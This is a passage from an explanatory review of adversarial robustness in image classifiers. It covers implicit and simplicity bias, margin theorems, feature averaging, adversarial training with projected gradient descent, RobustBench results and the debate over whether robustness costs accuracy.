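If adversarial examples were only errors in individual models, they would rarely transfer to other models, and nobody could train a useful classifier on them. This is true of Nakkiran's specially designed perturbations, but not of those from standard attacks. If attacks reverse real patterns in the data, fixing the model's errors will leave much of the vulnerability, and a model that ignores those patterns should usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images. If superposition causes the vulnerability, a network with more room for the same features should be harder to attack. Results from the toy networks support this, but testing it on a large network would require a way to change superposition without changing anything else.

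The accounts are mostly compatible. According to Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features, and this arrangement determines which perturbations work. Features would then interfere in similar ways in networks trained on similar data, so adversarial examples would transfer between them. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiments similarly, arguing that an attack that works through interference still activates features that are useful on ordinary images.

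The two explanations differ on what a perturbation must contain. If it reverses a pattern in the data, a change that makes a network classify a dog as a "frog" must include something that also helps to identify ordinary frogs. If it works through interference, it can consist of unrelated features that overlap with "frog" inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues used a simple task in which the correct answer can be recalculated after every change, and their attacks did not change it. The attacks exploited errors of compression, yet they still transferred between networks that arranged features similarly. Transfer alone therefore does not prove that an attack uses a real pattern, which also weakens the test used by Crawford and colleagues. The fixed-target experiment is better evidence of real patterns, because the new network had to classify ordinary photographs correctly.

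Even when a fragile pattern is real, a network can sometimes classify accurately without it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple two-feature dataset on which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adversarial training produces that classifier, while ordinary training produces one that is just as accurate but fragile, because it also uses the feature that an attacker can reverse.

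## Does gradient descent settle on fragile solutions when sturdier ones exist?

On the two-feature dataset that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the robust classifier is as accurate as the fragile one, so the training algorithm must tend to reach the fragile one for some other reason. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. Many solutions fit the data equally well, and the algorithm reaches some of them rather than others, although the loss doesn't explicitly reward those solutions.

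In a small linear model, gradient descent happens to reach a robust solution even though fragile ones fit the training data equally well. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and that the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to output their common value. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99). Gradient descent that starts from zero adjusts both weights by the same amount at each step, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5). If an attacker then raises x₁ by 0.01 and lowers x₂ by 0.01, the output doesn't change. With weights (100, −99), it would change by 1.99.

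Researchers have mostly seen implicit bias as a benefit. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a large network often has far more parameters than training examples, and that most of the parameter settings that fit those examples would fail on new ones. Gradient descent nevertheless tends to find settings that work on new examples, though these settings can still be fragile.

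### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several cues each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They count a cue as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the cue allows. The simplest cue needs one cut-off to separate the classes, while a five-band cue needs four because the classes alternate along a line.

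The researchers trained networks on data with 50 cues, one simple and 49 more complex, each with five bands. The complex cues were learnable, since networks reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple cue was missing. To find out which cues a trained network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex cues had no effect on the predictions and almost none on the networks' confidence.

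The same thing happened with images when Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten zero to every photograph of a car and a handwritten one to every photograph of a truck. Four well-known image networks learned only the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

This bias can also make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. If a classifier averages the evidence from d equally good cues, an attacker has to alter many of them, and the Euclidean length of the change must grow in proportion to √d. If the classifier uses a single cue, a change of fixed length is enough, however many other cues the data contain. When the researchers computed one perturbation meant to fool an image network on every input, 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

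Simplicity bias can even reduce ordinary accuracy. In another dataset, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and several seven-band cues were always right. The networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95%, and searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such experiments use partly artificial datasets because researchers lack a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The cues in a real photograph don't come in separate blocks that researchers can shuffle. The experiments therefore show how strong simplicity bias can be without measuring how strong it usually is.

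### Why a shortcut survives when the true cue is enough

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also learn shortcuts when the true cue is just as simple. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the easiest version of the cow and camel problem. Here the animal's shape always gives the right answer, a linear classifier can use it, and the background is right only most of the time. If both cues take the values +1 and −1, the classifier is

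score = w_shape × shape + w_background × background

The linear classifier with the widest margin gives the background no weight, and gradient descent would converge to it if training went on forever. In practice training stops, so some weight on the background remains.

The model gains its background weight in the first steps of training. At the start, the loss is about the same on every photograph, so each step changes the background weight in proportion to how much more often the background is right than wrong. If it is right in 95% of the photographs, the first step raises the background weight by 90% as much as the shape weight. Later, the photographs where the background is wrong limit its weight. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, the background weight settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47. The shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically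 with the number of steps, because the gradients shrink along with the loss. With steps of size 1, the background weight is about 24% of the shape weight after a thousand steps and about 11% after a million.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's influence relative to the shape's shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the example, the classifier still labels ordinary photographs correctly when their backgrounds are swapped. But after a thousand steps, a background cue about four times as strong as in training would outweigh the shape.

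They also found a reason why even endless training would not stop classifiers from using the shortcut on many datasets. Some real photographs are harder to classify by shape than others. In their experiments, the more examples a linear classifier had to fit, the larger its weights had to be, perhaps because a larger sample contains more unusual cases. The widest-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It can keep its weights small by using the background for most examples and the shape mainly for the few exceptions.

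Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples by shape. The theorem says that

1 − 2√r ≤ w_background ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Replacing the usual background with the wrong one then lowers the score by at least 1.2, which turns a correct score of 1 into a mistake. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper limit on the background weight falls to zero.

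To isolate the effect of early training steps in neural networks, the researchers built a dataset in which every image appeared once with a helpful spurious cue and once with a misleading one. They then copied the helpful versions until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Copying images doesn't change the geometry of the data, so the widest-margin classifier stays the same. But networks trained on the copied data relied more on the spurious cue, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 images.

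### A proof that the shortcut comes first

These theorems cover linear classifiers. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network through its whole training. Each input is a row of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label, so a linear classifier cannot learn the rule. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples, called the minority group. The remaining values are noise.

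The network has two layers of adjustable weights. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which means gradient descent on random batches, and every batch contains fresh examples. The theorem says that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, then after about (log d)/η steps of size η, with high probability,

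accuracy on the majority ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy on the minority ≤ d^(−C)

where C is a constant. As d grows, the network gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network would have learned XOR in about that many steps, so the correct rule was not too hard for it.

The proof explains how the network comes to rely on the shortcut instead of XOR. At first, the weights for both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start because it correlates with the label on its own. Soon the network just outputs the third value. The majority examples then produce little loss, so they hardly push the network towards XOR, and the minority examples are too rare to make up for it. A large shortcut weight also determines by itself whether a hidden unit is active, and a unit whose activity no longer depends on the first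 two values cannot combine them into XOR.

The condition on λ is strict, because the minority has to become ever rarer as the inputs get longer. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough constant minority, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. Some hidden units then computed XOR while others still carried the shortcut. In a simplified model of a single unit, the weight for XOR grows at the rate

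2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. So when exceptions are rare, a model may still learn the correct rule eventually, but training can end before it does. This would fit the Waterbirds network, which learned something about the birds but still relied heavily on the background.

### Margin in parameter space

If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves towards the solution with the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. An input's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, so these weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. The resulting classifier is about as robust to small perturbations as a linear classifier can be, at least when perturbations are measured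 by Euclidean length.

Vardi describes an extension of this result to many neural networks, which Lyu and Li proved and Ji and Telgarsky strengthened. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Two-layer ReLU networks are homogeneous. The theorem assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a training loss low enough that every example is already on the correct side. The parameters then keep growing, but their direction converges to that of a stationary point of this problem:

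minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ × N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here θ is the list of all parameters, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1), and N(xᵢ) is the network's output. At a stationary point, no tiny permitted change improves the objective to first order. A stationary point need not be the best solution, or even the best one nearby.

The margin in this problem is the score relative to the size of the parameters, not the distance from an input to the boundary. In a linear classifier, a larger margin means a larger distance, because the parameters are the slopes of the score. In a network, small parameters can still produce a boundary close to the examples.

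Suppose the data form 400 tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 200 for each class. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, and each is 100 from the origin. Any two centres are then about 141 apart, so no classifier can keep all of them more than about 71 from its boundary. One network has two hidden units, one for the average direction of the positive centres and one for the average direction of the negative centres. Another has 400 hidden units, each with a threshold that keeps its output at zero unless the input is near its cluster. Both networks can give every centre a score of exactly +1 or −1.

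| | Two averaging units | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parameters, ½‖θ‖² | 0.28 | about 400 |
| Change needed to flip a cluster centre | about 5 | at least 50 |

The averaging network has far smaller parameters, so it is much better by the theorem's standard, but an attacker needs only a tenth of the change to fool it. Each centre extends only about 7 units in the average direction of its class. The attacker can cancel that small component without changing the rest of the input.

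### Clusters, averages and short perturbations

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can lead to this kind of fragility. Their m training examples are d-dimensional vectors of length √d, nearly at right angles to one another. They first constructed a robust network with one hidden unit for each example. Flipping its answer on any of these examples takes a change whose length is proportional to √d. No network could require a much larger change, because the examples are only about that far apart.

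They then showed that every stationary point of the margin problem is fragile, whatever the width of the network. The perturbation is

z = η × (y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ)

The perturbation z is the sum of the positive training examples minus the sum of the negative ones, scaled by a small number η. Subtracting z from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, changes the network's answer. If the classes are reasonably balanced, the length of z is at most on the order of √(d/m), where d is the input dimension and m is the number of training examples. For random examples, the theorem allows a dataset of roughly √d examples, which gives a perturbation of length about d^(1/4). With d = 10,000, that is about 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

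The perturbation depends on the training data but not on the particular network, so it works against every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach from those data. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer. The same perturbation also works on every training example, and some real perturbations work on nearly every example.

This theorem covers only attacks on the training examples, and it requires fewer training examples than dimensions. In the researchers' experiments, the same perturbation also changed the network's answer on almost all the examples in much larger datasets. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The number of training examples has no upper limit but must be at least somewhat larger than k. They proved that gradient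 flow then leads to a network that classifies new examples accurately but changes its answer after a perturbation much shorter than √d. Here too, a network exists that withstands perturbations proportional to √d.

They chose well-separated clusters because if examples of opposite classes were close together, no classifier could be robust, and a fragile solution would not reveal a flaw in the algorithm. Their result also connects the benefit and the harm of implicit bias, because the same stationary points that protect the network from overfitting make it fragile.

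These two proofs describe where training ends, but not what the hidden units learn on the way. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps, using perpendicular clusters, small initial weights and a network with fixed output weights. Each hidden unit's weights approached a nearly equal average of the cluster centres in one class, like the two averaging units in the example above. The table compares the orders of magnitude in the three papers.

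| Result | Examples under attack | Change that fools the trained network | Change that a robust network withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | training examples | √(d/m) | √d |
| Frei and colleagues | new examples | much less than √d | √d |
| Li and colleagues | new examples | √(d/k) | √d |

Li and colleagues also found a remedy that uses more detailed labels with the same images and algorithm. If the labels name the cluster instead of only the class, the network learns a separate direction for each cluster. Combining the cluster predictions into the original two classes then gives a classifier that withstands changes of size proportional to √d. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels also made networks more robust under ordinary training.

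This suggests that coarse labels are part of the problem. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can average over dogs, horses and deer. But networks trained with all ten CIFAR-10 labels still have about zero robust accuracy. If averaging is the cause, each of the ten classes must contain several patterns that the network merges, such as different poses or parts of a dog.

### A changed activation and a slow approach to the best margin

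Gradient descent does not average clusters in every architecture. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and the training procedure but replaced the ReLU. For inputs of length 1, their hidden unit outputs

ReLU(w · x) × (cosine of the angle between w and x)^(p − 1)

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens the response of a unit that does not point directly at the input. In the example with 400 clusters, the cosine between a cluster's centre and the average direction of its class is about 0.07. With p = 3, the response of a unit that points in the average direction shrinks by a factor of 200, while a unit that points at a single cluster keeps its full response to that cluster.

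Min and Vidal place their k cluster centres at a distance of 1 from the origin. They proved that a classifier built from class averages fails under changes of length about 1/√k (0.05 for 400 clusters), while one built from individual centres with p of at least 2 withstands changes of up to about 0.71. They constructed both classifiers by hand. They conjecture that training finds these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks in their own setting, but it is still unproven that the changed units lead training to the robust classifier. On real datasets, shallow networks with the changed units were much more robust than ordinary ones.

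Gradient descent can also converge to the most robust solution, but very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied perhaps the smallest nonlinear case, a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0, which gives a margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point) of 1. They proved that gradient descent converges to this boundary, but that for almost every initialization the gap between the actual margin and the best one shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

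The position of the boundary is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial parameters and whose denominator grows like ln t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps. A gap of 0.14 after a thousand steps is still 0.07 after a million, and it takes a trillion steps to reach 0.035. In the researchers' simulations, convergence from standard starting points was often even slower.

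This result is consistent with the theorems about clusters. When each class has only one point, the class average is that point, so averaging does no harm. Likewise, for two clusters, the formula √(d/k) gives exactly half the distance between the centres, which is the best possible margin.

Slow convergence is also a much milder problem than convergence to the wrong place. A network with a gap of 0.14 has 86% of the best margin, a far less severe failure than the collapse of CIFAR-10 networks after a change of 3%. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in a part of them. For linear classifiers, some variants of gradient descent close the gap much faster by taking larger steps as the loss falls, but in nonlinear networks such steps can overshoot and leave ReLU units permanently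 inactive.

### Larger steps and rescaled data

If gradient descent is partly responsible for fragile solutions, changing its settings should change what the network learns from the same examples. There is evidence that this happens with shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. In one of their datasets, each image shows two handwritten digits. The dimmer digit determines the label, but the brighter one matches it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with large steps relied more on the dim digit and were more accurate once the bright digit no longer matched the label.

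The researchers report the same tendency across several kinds of networks, optimisers and datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They link it to confident mistakes on the exceptions. These mistakes produce the highest loss, so even a few can strongly influence the next training steps.

This might also explain why Shah and colleagues found no benefit from varying the learning rate. In their dataset with an unreliable simple cue, all the exceptions lay close to the cut-off, where a network that follows the cue has low confidence, so it would have made few confident mistakes at any learning rate. When a shortcut has no exceptions, as with the digits joined to cars and trucks, there are no mistakes for a higher learning rate to correct.

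Rescaling the data can also change which solution training reaches. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the internal outputs of a finished network. A cue that varies five times as widely as another needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. Since the margin problem penalises squared weights, that cue incurs only a twenty-fifth of the penalty. The widest-margin classifier therefore favours the cue that varies most, which may be the shortcut.

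Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction. It requires no knowledge of the shortcut. In an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples, the shortcut was right 90% of the time and varied five times as widely as the true cue. Probes fitted after whitening were almost perfectly accurate even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples. Whitening also made probes more robust on standard shortcut benchmarks.

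But a remedy for shortcuts may not help against small perturbations, and whitening could even make them more dangerous. Whitening gives more influence to directions in which the data hardly vary, where a small change is large compared with the natural variation. Barsbey and colleagues use "robustness" to mean robustness to spurious correlations, so their results do not show that large steps protect a network from an attacker who alters pixels.

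### From two-layer networks to deployed ones

The theorems on small perturbations show that gradient descent can produce a fragile network when a robust one exists. It is much less certain that this is why real image classifiers fail. Many of these classifiers are residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The margin theorem does not apply to them because they are not homogeneous, and Vardi wrote in 2022 that their implicit bias was not well understood. The theorem also describes a limit that training may approach extremely slowly. When training stops earlier, the size of the initial parameters can affect the outcome. Li and colleagues avoid relying on this limit, but only for a two-layer network with small initial weights.

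The assumptions about the data are probably a bigger obstacle. In the theorems, the clusters are far apart and nearly perpendicular, and a researcher who knows the centres can write down a robust network. Nobody has shown that photographs of dogs and ships form such clusters, or knows how to write down a robust classifier for them. People resist small perturbations, which suggests that a robust classifier exists, but not that a network of the same size could learn it from the same examples.

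The theorems match some behavior of real networks, above all the transfer of adversarial examples between models trained on the same data. They do not explain the perturbations Nakkiran designed to fool one network and no other. Gradient descent cannot be the only cause of fragility, because ordinary training produced a much more robust network when Ilyas and colleagues changed only the images. In the theorems, too, fragility comes from a combination of clustered data, coarse labels, ReLU units and gradient descent, and researchers have found ways to reduce it by changing the labels or the units.

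The theorems give more reason to doubt two common remedies, larger networks and more data. Frei and colleagues' results hold for networks of any width and arbitrarily large training sets, so in their setting, a developer who adds hidden units or collects more examples from the same clusters still gets an accurate network that a small perturbation can fool.

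## What happens when the attacker is written into the training objective?

Adversarial training fits the model to training examples that have been altered to make it fail, instead of the originals. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way correctly classify nearly three quarters of test images under attack, while ordinarily trained classifiers get none right. However, adversarial training takes more computing time and data, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered examples, and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

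### An attack inside every training step

Mądry and colleagues proposed to choose the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) × [max over δ of loss(f(x₁ + δ), y₁) + … + max over δ of loss(f(xₙ + δ), yₙ)]

This is the adversarial risk, averaged over the training examples. Each inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the gradient sign step:

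x ← clip(x + α × sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, recomputed at every step, and α is the step size. The clipping moves any value that has gone more than ε from the original back to the limit. For each batch of examples, the algorithm does the following:

1. It moves every image to a random point within the allowed range.
2. It takes k PGD steps from there, with the parameters held fixed.
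3. It computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the parameters, and updates the parameters as usual.

The researchers used seven steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3 on MNIST.

Step 3 needs justification, because changing the parameters also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, allows this change to be ignored if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

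The attack might also get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but all with almost the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better.

Training against a weak attack is not enough to make a network robust to stronger ones. Networks trained against a single gradient sign step with a large ε learned to resist that step but had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training.

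Their best CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The MNIST network did much better, with 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary update. An update with seven steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one, and an update with ten steps about eleven times. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, says this extra computation makes the method hard to scale up. Some versions need less computation, and three that RobustBench describes as focused on speed have robust accuracies between 43% and 45%, close to the original method's.

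### A penalty on steepness

For a small ε, the linear approximation behind the gradient sign step also shows what adversarial training does to the network. The worst allowed change raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so the objective for one example is roughly

loss(f(x), y) + ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

where n is now the number of input values. Ordinary training minimises only the first term. The second is a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around the image, and it is largest for a network that adds up thousands of weak cues.

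Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a more exact version for two-layer ReLU networks and an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the numbers of examples and hidden units grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the solutions approach a classifier that has the lowest possible standard risk and, among such classifiers, best combines small gradients with low complexity. In this limit, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy and only replaces gradient descent's implicit bias in selecting among equally good solutions. But the theorem applies only as ε approaches zero, and with an ε of 8/255 the most accurate classifier may not be robust at all.

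Measurements on real networks also show that adversarial training makes a network's outputs change less when its input changes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched around each CIFAR-10 test image for the largest ratio of change in the outputs to change in the image. That ratio averaged 426 for ordinary training and 26 for adversarial training.

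### Seven years of higher scores

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result has held up well under these tests, at 44.04% accuracy. The table shows some later results from the April 2026 ranking.

| Year | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
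| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | extra images, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, and it was still in first place nearly two years later. (Researchers have to submit their networks, so better ones may exist.)

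Several entries in the ranking differ only in training data or only in network size, which helps separate the two effects. In a 2020 paper, adding extra images to the training of one network design raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and standard accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. A 2021 paper reports robust accuracies of 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% for three networks of increasing size, all trained with 100 million synthetic images. The best network trained without any extra images, real or synthetic, reached 58.09%.

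More data and larger networks therefore help once the objective includes an attack, but small gains require large increases in scale. Between 2023 and 2024, using six times as many synthetic images and a larger network raised accuracy under attack by three percentage points. The 2024 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set, and still fails on more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

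Scores are lower on harder tasks. The best ImageNet network that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list in *RobustBench* has a standard accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%, even though the customary limit on perturbations there is only 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

### Why robustness takes more examples

An adversarially trained network can be robust on its training images without being robust on new ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, such a network correctly classified about 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 43.51% of the test images. The gap between training and test accuracy on unattacked images was much smaller, at 16 points.

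More data should narrow such a gap, and robustness may, in theory, need more data than accuracy does. Yang and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' example of a linear classification problem that takes more examples to solve robustly than accurately.

For example, suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values averages 0.06 above mid-grey for one class and 0.06 below it for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25. Changing every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, cannot reverse these averages, so a linear classifier with equal weights is almost perfectly robust. Now suppose that the learner has to estimate each weight by averaging the corresponding value over a few training examples, with its sign flipped for the darker class.

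| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 33% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 76% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99% |

With a single example, the weights are mostly noise. On an ordinary image, the noise largely cancels out. An attacker, however, can exploit every weight, and large accidental weights are as useful to the attacker as large correct ones. Suppose the images get larger while the cues and ε shrink together, so that one example is still just enough for standard accuracy. The number of examples this learner needs for robustness then grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values.

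### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no amount of data can produce a classifier that is both robust and accurate. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong cue equals y in 95% of examples, and each of d weak cues equals η × y plus noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak cues and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak cue matches y 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches y 99.9% of the time.

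An attacker allowed to shift every value by 2η (0.06 here) can move each weak cue's average from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak cues then look exactly as they would in the other class, while the strong cue, which is +1 or −1, hardly changes.

Suppose that a classifier has a standard accuracy of 99%. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong cue is wrong and the weak cues point to the right answer. Even if all the classifier's errors are among these, it misclassifies at most a fifth of them, so when the cues conflict it sides with the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attack on a typical example creates the same conflict, except that now the strong cue is right. The classifier therefore gets at most 20% of these attacked examples right, and since they make up 95% of the total, its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general,

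robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − standard accuracy)

where p is how often the strong cue is right. At a standard accuracy of 96% the limit is 76%. At 95% it is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong cue reaches it. The result requires that the strong cue is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can shift each value by at least 2η.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the attack in this task can change the true label, which is a serious problem for the argument. In the ordinary data, an input whose strong cue is +1 and whose weak cues average −0.03 almost always belongs to class −1, so a classifier that answers −1 is right by the only standard the task provides. The adversarial risk assumes that no allowed change alters an input's true class, but the changes allowed here come close to doing so.

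Photographs differ in one respect because people can tell whether an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. If fine patterns predict "dog" on ordinary photographs, as the relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest, an attacker can reverse them without changing what people see. The task could then describe a network that uses such patterns, provided that the visible cues alone are less accurate, which nobody has shown.

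Yang and colleagues argue that robustness and accuracy are compatible for commonly used image datasets. They compared every CIFAR-10 training image with the nearest image from another class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. In three other datasets, the smallest distance was also more than twice ε after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

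If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly, even after any change smaller than r. It measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest class. An altered image of a dog is less than r from the original and therefore more than r from every image of a cat. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times ε.

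This proves less than it seems to, because building the classifier requires every picture of a dog that could occur, and a developer has a few thousand. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite collection don't prove that the whole distribution is separated. Their measure is also easy to satisfy, because two images count as 0.212 apart if a single one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. Two photographs of the same dog, taken a second apart, could easily differ that much in one value.

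Their experiments are more persuasive. They combined TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. If both can rise together, the network trained without dropout had not reached a fundamental limit.

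Stutz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 while keeping the network design the same. More images made the networks more accurate without making them less robust. The team also attacked the networks with images altered in ways that occur naturally in the data, such as a bolder letter or a handwritten 8 without its tail. Training on these altered images improved standard accuracy, which is plausible because such images could have occurred in the test set.

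The effect of adversarial training on accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could raise standard accuracy when training examples were few, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets. With few examples, a network probably benefits from training that specifies which changes to ignore.

The best robust networks have narrowed the gap in standard accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the leading CIFAR-10 network is only about one point less accurate than the ordinarily trained network in the ranking, although the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The network most robust to changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5 has a standard accuracy of 95.54%, higher than the ordinary network's 94.78%. On CIFAR-100, a system that combines a robust network with a second network is nearly eight points more accurate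 than the most robust entry, and its robustness is less than one point lower. Training for robustness does reduce accuracy for a given network and dataset, but these results give little reason to think that the reduction is fixed.

### Protection against other changes

Adversarial training lowers the loss within one set of perturbations, and the protection can end abruptly at the edge of that set. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply for slightly larger changes.

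The usual limit on the Euclidean length of the attacker's change allows some changes that the usual per-value limit forbids, and vice versa, so robustness under one limit doesn't guarantee robustness under the other.

How well robustness to one kind of attack carries over to others depends partly on the network's architecture. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet networks against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, and also tested them against attacks that limit the total change to the image. Networks that began with a few convolutional layers, which scan the image in small overlapping windows, resisted these unfamiliar attacks better than networks that began by cutting the image into patches.

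Adversarial training can make a network more sensitive to ordinary image damage. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of damage in that test. Still, a developer who chose one of these three networks for an outdoor camera because it was "robust" would get a worse classifier on foggy days.

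### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers have proposed many other defences, and many failed when someone attacked them properly. Four published defences near the bottom of the RobustBench ranking have standard accuracies of about 89% to 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

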